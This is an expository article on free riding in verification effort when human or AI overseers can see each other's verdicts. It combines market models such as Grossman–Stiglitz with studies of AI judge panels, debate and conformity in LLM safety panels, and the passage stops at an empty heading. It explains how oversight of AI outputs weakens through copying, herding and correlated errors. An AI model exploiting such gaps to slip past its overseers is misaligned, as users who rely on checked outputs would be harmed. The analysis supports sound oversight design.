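# Free riding on verification effort when overseers can see each other's verdicts

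## How seeing other verdicts can weaken the reason to check

Free riding on verification effort occurs when several people or AI models judge the same work and each checks it less carefully because the others' checking already brings most of the benefit. The idea comes from economics, where it explains why people contribute too little to things that everyone enjoys. Specialists in security and reliability have applied it to guards and inspectors. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that posting more guards at nuclear sites could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added that the same issue arises in almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Panels that judge AI output are a recent case, and in many of them members can see each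 other's verdicts.

An *overseer* is a person or AI model whose job is to judge whether an output is correct or acceptable and report a *verdict*, such as approve, reject or a score. *Verification effort* is the time, attention, money or computation used to reach that verdict. The subject is difficult largely because an approval after an hour of testing looks exactly like an approval after a glance.

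### Panels of overseers

In the most familiar kind of panel, people rate a model's answers. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers read AI-generated answers in Icelandic one at a time, scored each on seven criteria and flagged any source that looked outdated, irrelevant or untrustworthy. Language models can do similar work. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers mark 600 solutions to programming problems as correct or incorrect.

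Judges of an AI debate can form a panel too. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge directly. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, one agent recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument and doesn't have to survey every destination. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie",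 which Irving and his coauthors treat as an empirical matter. Later work such as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested debate with human judges. The original proposal has one judge, but if several people or models read the same transcript and each pick a winner, each can lean on the others' picks.

In a *blind panel*, members give their verdicts without seeing anyone else's, while in a *visible panel* they first see individual verdicts or a running total. The Icelandic reviewers were a blind panel. Shu's models were blind in the first round, and in later rounds each saw the other six verdicts with short excerpts of the reasoning behind them. A person may also see a machine's verdict before giving their own. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes software that shows human reviewers the labels an AI judge has already chosen. The reviewers must pick a label from the full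 list instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". This is meant to guard against automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it.

Overseers can judge simultaneously or in turn, but this is separate from whether they see each other's verdicts. A panel that votes over several weeks is still blind if nobody sees the earlier votes. When overseers judge in turn and can see all earlier verdicts, those who judge later see more of them, so members of the same panel can have quite different incentives to check.

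Some procedures combine the two designs. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied why AI coding agents submit wrong programs that have passed the agents' own tests. Three language models independently classified 249 such failures. The researchers accepted the labels in the 104 cases where all three models gave identical sets. They passed the other 145 to a fourth model, along with the three earlier classifications and the reasons for them, and told it not to count votes or defer to any one judge. This procedure adds a check only where the overseers disagree, so a mistake that all three made gets no further review.

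### Free riding and the things that resemble it

*Free riding* means checking less because other people's checking already provides most of the benefit. In Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?*, a former university department head writes that documents sometimes still had glaring errors after passing through a series of reviewers, because everyone assumed that someone else would read them carefully. Free riding can happen even when reviewers can't see each other's verdicts. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, models a team whose members monitor a system independently and all suffer a punishment if an error gets through. Each member's chance of missing the error rises as the team grows, even though nobody sees anyone else's findings.

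*Copying* is narrower and does require a visible verdict. The overseer reports someone else's verdict instead of checking, as when a reviewer sees two approvals on a form and adds a third without reading the document.

An overseer can also check an output and then have good reasons to set her own finding aside. Suppose two colleagues have approved an output, and a third reads it and finds weak grounds for rejecting it. If the colleagues are as competent as she is, their two approvals may outweigh her one doubt, and she approves. This is *herding*, and it too requires visible verdicts. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory of how herding affects later verdicts. Once the earlier verdicts are strong enough that a person would follow them whatever her own evidence, later people learn nothing new from her verdict. They are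 in the same position, so they follow as well. This is an *information cascade*, and it can settle on the wrong answer even though everyone in it reasoned correctly.

*Conformity* looks like herding from the outside, but a conforming overseer reports the majority's verdict even though her own evidence or reasoning still supports a different one. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), language models raised more false alarms about harmless content after reading that their peers had labelled it unsafe. The researchers had invented these peers, so conformity requires a visible verdict, but the verdict need not be real. In practice, conformity is hard to distinguish from herding. When a dissenting judge in Shu's panel drops a correct objection after seeing the majority's verdict, the switch alone is not enough to tell whether the judge gave in to the majority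 or treated its verdict as evidence.

Finally, overseers can make the same mistakes even when they can't see each other's verdicts. *Correlated errors* are errors that fall on the same items more often than chance would produce. For example, two models with similar training may both miss the same bug. Researchers measure the resulting loss of information with an *effective number of judges*, the number of fully independent judges who would provide as much information as the actual panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges and estimated that the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges with average correlation ρ, gives the same figure. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a worse case, in which nine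 models provided only as much information as about two independent judges.

An error that slips past a large panel is thus weak evidence of free riding. In his summary of Sagan, the design writer Don Norman distinguishes shirking from shared failures, then offers the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of shirking. Genesis crashed after reviews by more than 100 people, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the error survived partly because so many people were involved. He may be right, but 100 diligent reviewers working from the same misleading drawing would also have missed the error.

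### A worked example

Suppose one output in ten is bad. A check takes an overseer 1 unit of effort, catches 80% of bad outputs and never flags a good one. Any overseer can stop an output by rejecting it. If a bad output passes, every overseer loses 20 units.

For an overseer working alone, a check pays off only when the output is bad and the check catches it. Its expected value is

0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6,

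which is more than the cost of 1, so she checks. Put generally, a check is worth 16 times the probability that the output is bad, and it pays whenever that probability is above one in sixteen, or 6.25%.

A second overseer now sees the first one's approval, and knows that a real check lies behind it. Out of 100 outputs, 90 are good and win approval. Of the 10 bad ones, the first check catches 8 and misses 2. That makes 92 approvals, 2 of them mistaken, so the chance that an approved output is bad is

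0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%.

A second check is worth about 0.35 (0.022 × 0.8 × 20), so the second overseer skips it and approves. This estimate is generous because it assumes that her check would catch 80% of what the first one missed. If the two overseers tend to overlook the same things, the check is worth less.

Her decision is sensible for her, since she bears only 20 units of the harm from a bad output, but it may be bad for everyone else. Second checks on the approved outputs would cut the share of all outputs that are bad and get through from 2% to 0.4%. Those checks are worth the effort if a bad output does more than 57.5 units of harm in total, including harm to users outside the panel.

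The calculation also assumes that she knows how her colleague reached the first verdict. Usually she sees only the approval and has to guess at the effort behind it. If her colleague checks only half of the outputs and approves the rest unread, 96 of every 100 outputs are approved and 6 of those are bad. That is 6.25%, exactly the rate at which a second check breaks even. She will skip the check if she believes that her colleague checks more than half the time. If she is wrong, an output may receive both approvals without anyone having checked it.

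The same threshold applies when the AI system improves. If only one output in twenty were bad, even the lone overseer would stop checking. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how the pay needed to keep people putting effort into review rises sharply as errors become rarer. A trusted approval similarly weakens the next overseer's reason to check, even when the AI has not improved.

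The result is starker when checks can err in both directions. Bikhchandani and his coauthors consider people who act in turn, where each may pay for a signal that is right with the same probability, better than a coin toss. The first person buys a signal and acts on it. If the second person bought a signal that contradicted the first, she would be back at even odds and could still do no better than imitate the first person. The signal is therefore worth nothing to her, and she will not buy it at any price. The same is true for everyone after her, so a hundred people end up with only one person's information. Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades*, describe a model in which checking can continue past that point. An investigation no longer helps someone decide how to act once even a failed one would not change the decision, but a separate reward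 for discovering proof can still make it worthwhile.

### Why hiding the verdict is not enough

The visible approval seems to be the culprit, and the obvious remedy is to hide it. Suppose, then, that the second overseer sees no verdict and merely knows that her colleague will check. Her own check matters only if the output is bad, her colleague misses it and she catches it:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.32.

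This is slightly less than the 0.35 the check was worth after a visible approval, because in 8 cases out of 100 her colleague has already rejected the output and her check would be wasted. So she again skips the check.

Hiding verdicts makes copying impossible but does not reduce this kind of free riding. It can also leave overseers unsure who should check. If each of two overseers expects the other to check, neither does, and all 10 bad outputs in 100 pass. Models with many overseers predict how often this happens.

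### When pay depends on agreement

The cases so far assume that every overseer suffers when a bad output passes. Many overseers have no such stake, and their employer often cannot tell whether a verdict was right. Bohren and Kravitz analyse a firm that cannot verify its workers' output directly, so it gives several workers the same task and uses each one's report to judge the others. A crude version of this scheme pays overseers for agreeing with the majority.

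Suppose a rule pays an overseer whenever her verdict matches the majority's, represented here by one colleague who checks, and she loses nothing from bad outputs. If she can see the colleague's verdict, she copies it and collects the payment every time without checking. Checking could only hurt her, because if she found an error that her colleague missed, she would have to give up the payment or keep quiet.

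If her colleague's verdict is hidden and she approves everything unread, she will still match it in 92 cases out of 100. Checking raises that to 96.8, because both approve the 90 good outputs, and of the 10 bad ones both catch 6.4 and both miss 0.4. The check is therefore worth 4.8% of the payment and covers its cost once the payment exceeds about 21. Unlike in the earlier example, hiding the verdicts restores a weak incentive to check, whereas with visible verdicts there is none at any rate of pay. This works only as long as the colleague checks too, because if both approve everything unread, they always agree.

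*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of people and programs that earn rewards for auditing the reasoning of AI models. Its design addresses two kinds of free riding. Some auditors might wait for the early votes and then vote the same way. To prevent this, the design uses *commit-reveal*, a procedure in which everyone submits a sealed verdict before anyone opens one. Other auditors might approve every step without reading it, since most steps are sound anyway (70 to 85%, by the researchers' estimate). Sealed votes don't prevent this, so the researchers also propose planting steps with known errors.

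### Effort and accuracy

The arithmetic gives reasons to expect less checking, but a panel's effort and accuracy don't always change together. Overseers who give less time to outputs that a careful colleague has approved may give more to disputed ones, and the panel may catch just as many errors. Conformity can lower accuracy without reducing effort, if the one person who found the error votes with the rest. To tell these cases apart, someone has to measure the work as well as record the verdicts, for example by timing it.

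*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) reports how long people took to review AI-generated video advertisements with AI judges' findings either shown or hidden. Different people worked under each condition, so the paper treats the times as descriptive only. One reviewer judged the same 60 advertisements both ways, about two weeks apart. This removes differences between people, but the reviewer may have remembered some of the advertisements from the first pass. A firmer test would randomly show or hide other overseers' verdicts on outputs whose correctness the researchers already know, and record the effort behind each verdict. It could show whether overseers put in less effort when they can see one another's verdicts, and whether the panel becomes less accurate.

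## Market models: why a fully informative price leaves no reward for research

An investor can pay to research a company, or she can look at its share price, which already reflects what other investors have concluded from their research. If the price reflected everything that research could uncover, nobody would pay for research, and the price would then have no findings to reflect. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, built an exactly solvable model of this problem in response to the efficient markets hypothesis, the view that prices always fully reflect all available information.

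### The Grossman–Stiglitz model

Traders can hold a safe asset or a risky one. Each unit of the risky asset pays

u = θ + ε,

where θ (theta) is the part of the return that a trader can learn at a cost c, and ε (epsilon) is the part that nobody can know in advance. All traders dislike risk equally. Each decides whether to pay for θ and then chooses how much of the risky asset to buy. To keep the formulas short, suppose that the safe asset pays no interest.

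A trader who has paid buys (θ − P)/(aσ²) units, where P is the price, a is her aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of ε. Good news leads informed traders to buy more, which pushes the price up. Uninformed traders know from experience how prices relate to returns, so they treat a high price as a sign of good news.

The sign is unreliable because the supply of the risky asset also varies at random, and the uninformed traders can't observe it. A high price may mean that θ is high, or just that few units are for sale. Grossman and Stiglitz show that seeing the price is equivalent to seeing

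w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − x̄),

where λ (lambda) is the share of traders who are informed, x is the supply and x̄ is its average. The second term is noise. It shrinks as λ grows, because more informed trading makes the price respond more to θ and relatively less to supply.

Traders move between the two groups until both do equally well. As long as some traders pay and others don't, this means that

e^(ac) × √[Var(u|θ) / Var(u|P)] = 1.

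Var(u|θ) is the uncertainty about the return that remains for someone who knows θ, and Var(u|P) is what remains for someone who knows only the price. The ratio captures the advantage of being informed, and e^(ac) captures how much the cost hurts a trader with risk aversion a. The condition is easier to read when solved for the cost:

c = (1/2a) × ln[Var(u|P) / Var(u|θ)].

The right-hand side is the most a trader would pay to learn θ when she can already see the price. It falls as more traders become informed, because the price then reveals more about θ. The share of informed traders settles where this amount equals the cost of learning θ.

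The table gives a numerical example of the model and four variations. In the first case, a = 1, θ and ε each have a variance of 1, research costs 0.1 and supply has a standard deviation of 0.2. Informativeness is the squared correlation between the price and θ, so a value of 1 would mean that the price reveals θ exactly.

| Case | Share of traders who pay | Informativeness of the price |
|---|---|---|
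| Starting case | 38% | 0.78 |
| Research costs half as much | 58% | 0.89 |
| θ makes up 75% of the variance of u instead of 50% | 29% | 0.93 |
| Supply is twice as noisy | 75% | 0.78 |
| Supply is a tenth as noisy | 4% | 0.78 |

When research is cheaper, more traders pay for it and the price becomes more informative. Better research makes θ more valuable to know, but it also leads informed traders to trade more aggressively, so the price reveals more of what they know. In this example the second effect is larger, so fewer traders pay even though the price becomes more informative. If research had been much worse to begin with, improving it would have led more traders to pay.

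The last two rows contain what Grossman and Stiglitz call a remarkable result. Noise makes the price harder to read, which raises the reward for research, which brings in more informed traders, and they restore the price to exactly its former informativeness. The amount of noise drops out of the solution altogether:

informativeness = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε.

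### Why the equilibrium breaks down

As the noise shrinks towards zero, the share of traders who pay for θ does too, while informativeness stays at 0.78. With no noise at all, the model has no equilibrium, because some traders would want to switch whatever the share. If any positive share of traders pays for θ, the price reveals it exactly, and each of them would do better to save the 0.1 and read the price. If nobody pays, the price reveals nothing about θ, and learning it would be worth ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, to a trader, which is more than the 0.1 it costs.

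This argument assumes a competitive market, in which each trader is so small that she takes the price as given and expects it to be just as informative if she stops doing research. She would behave differently if she knew that the price depended on her.

A real market would probably close before it reached this point. Grossman and Stiglitz show that trading falls to zero as noise disappears, because traders end up with nearly the same beliefs and have little reason to trade. If running the market costs anything, there is soon too little trade to support it. They also show that opening a second market can cause the breakdown, because two prices that depend on θ in different ways may together reveal information that neither reveals alone.

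### Noise traders

The model includes random supply only to stop people from deducing θ from the price. Pálvölgyi and Venter (2015), in *Multiple Equilibria in Noisy Rational Expectations Economies*, point out that noise traders would have the same mathematical effect. A *noise trader* trades for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, for example because she needs cash or has mistaken a rumour for news.

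Black (1986), in *Noise*, argued that there would be very little trading in individual shares without noise traders, who are willing to trade when they would be better off abstaining. Without them, someone with information about a firm could expect only another informed person to take the other side of a trade, and one of the two would have to be making a mistake. Noise traders lose money as a group, and their losses pay for other people's research.

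In Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), noise traders also provide camouflage. One insider knows what an asset is worth, noise traders place random orders, and competing dealers set the price after seeing only the total. The insider's expected profit from a single round of trading is

½ × σ_v × σ_u,

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the asset's value and σ_u is that of the random orders. With no random orders, the dealers could work out what she knows from what she orders, and she would earn nothing. If the noise doubles, she doubles her orders and her profit. The price is no worse for it: a round of trading halves the dealers' uncertainty about the value, measured as a variance, however much noise there is. Kyle's insider gets her information free, but her profit shows how much she would be willing to pay for it.

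Economists disagree about whether more noise makes prices less accurate. Black expected it to do so even though it attracts more research, because informed traders limit their bets and can never be sure that their information isn't already in the price. He noted that in Kyle's models more noise traders can make a market more efficient. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, the additional research offsets the additional noise, so prices stay as accurate as before.

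Noise can even drive informed traders away. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, consider two assets that pay the same certain dividend r. They ought to sell for the same price, but noise traders misjudge the future price of one of them by an amount that changes unpredictably. Suppose that they have turned gloomy and its price has dropped. Sophisticated investors know that the asset is cheap. They also have to sell it next period, when the noise traders may be gloomier still, so they buy cautiously. This risk alone lowers the asset's price by

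2γμ²σ_ρ² / [r(1 + r)²],

where γ is the investors' aversion to risk, μ is the share of noise traders and σ_ρ² is the variance of their misjudgments. Investors who could wait for the price to recover would bet more heavily. Nobody in this model pays for research, since the sophisticated investors already know what the asset is worth. But few people would pay for research that is too risky to use.

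### Manipulators

Some people trade to move a price, for example because a policy decision depends on it. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that such traders can make the price more accurate. Their Kyle-style model includes a manipulator who wants to bring the price close to some target. Other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and can allow for it, so the average push has no effect on prices. The unpredictable part of the push works like noise, which raises the return to informed trading and can make the price more accurate on average.

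In Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson defends the idea that manipulators can make prices more accurate, in reply to a worry that fossil-fuel companies would distort betting markets on climate change. He agrees that a manipulator's purchase raises the price if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. But he argues that other traders who expect manipulators will do more research beforehand, in the hope of winning their money, and that this improves accuracy. He adds that this is not an absolute guarantee.

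Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how fully traders reverse price manipulation. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a betting site where users play for standing and for winnings that they can give to charity. In each market, they randomly chose to raise the price by five percentage points with a bet, lower it by five, or do nothing. Prices moved part of the way back, fastest in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets recovered more fully if they had more traders or if another site offered odds on the same question. A second experiment, with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

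This doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea, because nobody expected the bets and so nobody had done extra research in advance. It does suggest that a wrong price often fails to attract enough people to correct it. Rasooly and Rozzi think a five-point push may have lasted because it was small enough to look plausible, and traders who learn from prices took it for information. Laboratory results are also less encouraging than the theory. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded manipulators can make a market's prices uninformative. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports that managers who merely suspect manipulation make worse decisions.

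### Can research pay without noise?

Several economists have tried to solve the paradox without noise traders. In Jackson and Peck's (1994) *Costly Information Acquisition, Price Volatility, and Efficiency in Competitive Market Games*, traders must decide how much to bid or offer before any price exists, as in a sealed-bid auction. They can't free-ride on a price they haven't seen, so some buy information, and fewer do so as it becomes more expensive. In the basic version of the model, this research uses up resources and produces nothing, so a tax heavy enough to stop it would be an improvement. When the information also helps people make better investments, a subsidy may make more sense.

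In the model in Vives (2014), *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, traders can see the price, and the asset is worth different amounts to different traders. A bank that bids for central-bank funds, for example, cares about what the funds would fetch elsewhere and about its own need for cash. Each trader's research produces a single estimate that combines the part of the value common to all traders with the part specific to her. In equilibrium the price reveals the average value exactly, but a trader still needs her own research to learn how far her value differs from that average, so she has a reason to pay for it.

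How strong a reason depends on how closely the traders' values agree. In Vives's model they buy information only if the correlation between their values is below

1 − τ√(2kh),

where τ is the precision of what everyone knows at the start (one divided by the variance), k is the cost of taking large positions and h is the cost of the first small improvement in precision. With τ = k = 1 and h = 0.02, the limit is 0.8. At any higher correlation the paradox returns: a trader gains from research if nobody else does any, and loses from it if the others do. When the asset is worth exactly the same to everyone, the correlation is 1, which is never below the limit, however cheap research is.

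Grossman and Stiglitz assume that a trader's appetite for a given gamble doesn't depend on her wealth. Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, attributes the problem to this assumption and replaces it with more common ones, under which richer people take larger gambles. In one such case, the price of a bet is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' probabilities, and averaging loses information. Suppose that two equally rich traders start from even odds and find independent evidence. If it leaves one at 90% and the other at 50%, the combined evidence supports a probability of 90%. If it leaves both at 70%, the combined evidence supports about 84%. The price is 70% either way, so someone who sees only the price can't tell the two cases apart and may still gain from research.

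In Breugem's calculations, the loss is the share of the variation in the combined evidence that the price fails to explain before traders learn from it. This is about 1% when traders are alike, but 60% when the boldest traders know the least. The argument has a gap, because a fully revealing equilibrium exists in this model too. In Breugem's formula, a trader whose belief matches the price doesn't trade. If the price revealed everything, all traders would share one belief, nobody would want to trade and the market would clear. Breugem argues that a trace of noise would lead to the partly revealing equilibrium instead, but this relies on a continuity assumption that is unproved in the draft.

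Even noise doesn't guarantee a reward for research. Pálvölgyi and Venter prove that the Grossman–Stiglitz solution is the only one in which the price varies smoothly, and they construct others in which it jumps. Uninformed traders can infer from the jumps which range the news and the supply fall into. With enough jumps, the price reveals almost everything despite the noise, so the paradox returns.

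### Reading a panel's average as a price

An overseer who sees the average of her colleagues' verdicts before giving her own is in much the same position as a trader who sees the price before deciding whether to pay for research. For both, further work is worth only what it would add to what they can already see. The worked example in the previous section had this form, with a check worth 1.6 units to a lone overseer but only 0.35 after a colleague's approval.

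The closest market model for AI overseers may be Shimao's *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026), because much of the work in it consists of analysing records that everyone can read. Overseers, too, usually all examine the same output. Shimao finds that extra computing power is worth

(1/a) × the information it adds about the payoff, given the price and the trader's own clues.

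The Grossman–Stiglitz condition has the same form, with θ in place of the extra computation. In simulated markets of neural networks, upgrading to a more capable forecasting model was worth 44% less once many competitors had upgraded. Seeing the price also became 12.4% more useful to an observer with little computing capacity and 6.8% less useful to an advanced one. If panels behave the same way, weaker judges have the most to gain from copying a strong panel.

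The danger of adding a second price also applies to oversight. An overseer who sees only the average of her colleagues' verdicts has to guess how many of them really checked and how sure they were. If she also sees confidence scores, comments and time spent, she has less to guess, and copying becomes safer.

The market reward for correcting a mistake doesn't carry over to panels of overseers. A trader who discovers that a price is too low can profit by buying, and she earns more when the error is larger. An overseer who discovers that the average verdict is wrong can only cast her own vote. If bad outputs harm her too, she gets a small share of the benefit of preventing them. If her employer pays for agreement with the majority, she loses money by correctly voting against it. Applying the market models to panels is therefore too optimistic in one respect, because in those models mistakes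 attract people who profit from fixing them.

Noise that is harmless in the Grossman–Stiglitz model can do damage in a panel, because a careful overseer gains nothing from colleagues who vote at random. Their votes make the average less trustworthy, which gives her more reason to check, but there is no reason to expect enough extra checking to make up for their errors. The people who use the AI's output bear the harm. A biased overseer who wants certain outputs approved creates a similar problem. Hanson and Oprea's manipulator attracts informed traders because they expect to take the manipulator's money, but a panel offers no such profit.

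Unlike a market with a fully informative price, a panel of overseers probably has an equilibrium. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, traders respond to a price that their own trades help set. A running average contains only earlier verdicts, and the first overseer sees none, so she may have good reason to check. The panel is more likely to settle into a pattern where one overseer checks and many others copy. This is also harder to spot than the market's failure, because trading stops when traders have nothing to add, while overseers who have stopped checking still submit a full set of verdicts.

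Vives's solution fails when every overseer faces the same question, such as whether a proof is valid or a program has a bug. It could work if each overseer judges whether an answer suits a different group of users. An overseer could then learn from the average how suitable the answer is in general, but she would still have to check how well it serves her own group.

Hiding the average, as Jackson and Peck hide the price, helps only if overseers have an individual stake. It does nothing for overseers who all suffer equally from a bad output (see the previous section). Suppose each overseer earns a bonus when her own verdict proves correct, with the other numbers as before. In a blind panel, an overseer who approves without reading is right 90% of the time and one who checks is right 98%, so a check is worth 8% of the bonus. If she can see that a careful colleague has approved, a check raises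 her chance of being right only from 97.8% to 99.6%, which is worth about 1.7% of the bonus. If a check costs 1 unit, the bonus must exceed 12.5 units in the blind panel and 57.5 in the visible one to make checking worthwhile.

Such a bonus depends on someone learning the truth in time. In De Long and colleagues' model, investors hold back because they may have to sell before the price recovers. An overseer faces a similar risk each time she contradicts the panel if her manager reviews her record every month but errors take a year to surface.

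In a market, noise keeps prices from revealing everything, and the noise traders' losses pay for research. Panels of overseers may produce something like noise by accident. Dow and Gorton (1994), in *Noise Trading, Delegated Portfolio Management, and Economic Welfare*, describe portfolio managers who trade for no good reason because their clients can't distinguish a manager who looked for good trades and found none from one who did nothing. Dow and Gorton suggest that such trading may be a public good. An overseer who has checked carefully and found no fault has the same difficulty proving it, and she might invent an objection to look busy. Her objection would make the panel's average harder to interpret, but it would also delay a good output, and no colleague would be rewarded for recognizing that it was invented.

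The organisation that runs the panel could supply both the noise and the reward for checking. It could plant known errors, as Huang and colleagues propose for the TRUST network, but show each one with a false approval and pay every overseer who rejects it. If one in twenty displayed approvals were planted and a check caught 80% of them, paying more than 25 times the cost of one check for each catch would cover the cost of checking every approved output.

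## Models of overseers who vote together or in turn

The worked example covered only two overseers. When neither can see the other's verdict, each would rather leave the checking to her colleague, but the example did not establish how often either one checks. Game-theoretic models give this frequency for a panel of any size. They also cover panels that face someone who chooses when to cheat, and panels whose members vote in turn.

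### Blind panels that share a loss

Keep the example's numbers: one output in ten is bad, a check costs 1 unit and catches 80% of bad outputs, and a bad output that nobody rejects costs every overseer 20 units. Now let n overseers vote blind, each checking with the same probability q. An overseer's check changes the result only if the output is bad, she catches it and all her colleagues miss it. Each colleague misses a bad output with probability 1 − 0.8q, so her check is worth

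0.1 × 0.8 × 20 × (1 − 0.8q)^(n−1) = 1.6 × (1 − 0.8q)^(n−1).

If this is more than 1, she should always check, and if it is less, she never should. Overseers who all behave alike and check only some of the time must therefore be indifferent, which requires

(1 − 0.8q)^(n−1) = 1/1.6 = 0.625.

This is the symmetric equilibrium: nobody can gain by changing her own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. The whole panel misses a bad output with probability (1 − 0.8q)^n, so it catches

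1 − 0.625^(n/(n−1))

of them. That comes to 61% for two overseers and 44% for five, against 80% for one overseer working alone. With two, each checks 47% of the time, and with five, 14%. Nobody has to toss a coin. The same pattern arises if the cost of a check varies slightly from day to day and each overseer knows only her own.

The results change when each check takes less effort, as the table shows. Its columns give the share of bad outputs that the panel catches at three levels of effort per check.

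| Overseers | Cost 1 | Cost 0.3 | Cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 60.9% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 91.9% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 87.7% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 84.4% | 97.9% |
| No limit | 37.5% | 81.3% | 96.9% |

A second check is worth 0.32 to the overseer who makes it, so at a cost of 0.3 both members of a pair always check. A third check is worth only 0.064. As the panel grows, accuracy rises as long as every member finds it worthwhile to check, then falls. Whether a large panel does serious harm therefore depends on the cost of a check relative to each member's stake.

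The decline does not hurt the overseers themselves. A lone overseer who checks has an expected loss of 1.4 units: 1 for the effort of checking and 0.4 for the bad outputs she misses. With the same effort per check, each member of a panel in the symmetric equilibrium loses 1.25, whatever the panel's size. The users of the AI system bear the remaining losses. The example also favors checking by assuming that every member loses the full 20 units. If two overseers split that loss, a check would save each of them at most 0.8 units, less than the 1 unit of effort it takes, so neither would check.

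In other equilibria, everyone expects one particular overseer to check, so she does and the others skip, because a second check isn't worth the effort. The panel then catches 80% of bad outputs, as many as she would catch alone. A panel of five has five such equilibria, one for each member, and each member prefers one in which somebody else checks. Naming the responsible person would select one of these equilibria. A panel that names nobody may catch anywhere between 44% and 80% of bad outputs.

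### Committees that decide by majority

In many panels, a single rejection is not enough to block an output, and a check can pass a bad output or reject a good one. Suppose an output is equally likely to be good or bad. Checking lowers a member's payoff by 6 units and gives the right answer two times in three. Each member gains 100 units when the majority decides correctly. Members who haven't checked vote by tossing a coin.

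An overseer working alone raises her chance of a correct decision from 1/2 to 2/3 by checking, which is worth 16.7 units. In a panel of three, her vote matters only when her two colleagues disagree. If both have checked, this happens 4/9 of the time, so her check is worth 7.4 units, enough for all three to check. In a panel of five where everyone checked, each check would be worth only 4.9 units, too little for all five to check. In the symmetric equilibrium, each member of that panel checks 43% of the time. One overseer is right 67% of the time, a panel of three 74%, and a panel of five 63%. The panel of five does worse partly because members who haven't checked vote by coin toss, which they could avoid if they were allowed to abstain.

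Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, showed that a larger jury can decide worse because its members free ride. Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, summarises two studies of how to design committees with this problem in mind. Persico (2004) found that rules requiring a large majority are often a mistake, because they weaken members' incentive to gather information. Gerardi and Yariv (2008) found that the best committee size depends on how hard information is to get and how precise it is. They also showed that the best procedure may deliberately make poor use of members' reports, because a rule that always made the best use of them could leave members too little reason to investigate.

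Two results are more reassuring. In Martinelli's *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2006), voters choose how well to inform themselves. A large electorate can decide well even though each voter learns very little, provided the first small amount of information takes almost no effort to acquire. In *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2009), Koriyama and Szentes consider committees that pool their findings and then make the best decision. They prove that any committee larger than the best size still does better than a committee two members smaller than the best size. The right-hand column of the table is consistent with this result, since three overseers are best and an unlimited number still catch far more bad outputs than one does. Even so, the share of bad outputs that slip through nearly quadruples, from 0.8% with three overseers to 3.1% with an unlimited number.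 When the best size is one, as in the left-hand column, the result gives no guarantee, because no committee is two members smaller.

Large panels can also do worse without free riding, because each member has less time. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, compare one voter who has a whole time budget with several who split it. Suppose a person starts at 50% accuracy and gains ten percentage points per hour. One person with three hours reaches 80%. Three people with an hour each reach 60%, and their majority is right 65% of the time. The three must learn more than twice as fast as the single voter to beat her on a small budget, and more than three times as fast to beat her on every budget that leaves her short of certainty. They might learn that fast by sharing what they know. Researchers who find less effort per head in larger panels would have to rule out this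 explanation before blaming free riding.

Akkar goes furthest and argues for giving one member the whole decision. His committee faces a lobbyist who wants a policy enacted and can run a public test of it. Suppose the policy has an even chance of being good, and the most demanding member would approve it without investigating it herself once she was 90% sure it was good. If she alone decides, the lobbyist designs a test that every good policy and one in nine bad policies would pass. A pass makes her exactly 90% sure, so she approves any policy that passes, and nobody on the committee does any research. Akkar proves that no other voting rule would approve more good policies, approve fewer bad ones, or lead the committee to do less research.

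The corresponding arrangement for AI would be a developer who supplies test results to one demanding reviewer. But the proof requires the lobbyist to commit to a test in advance and disclose the result, whatever it is, so the argument would fail if the developer could run ten tests and publish only the best.

### When findings leak

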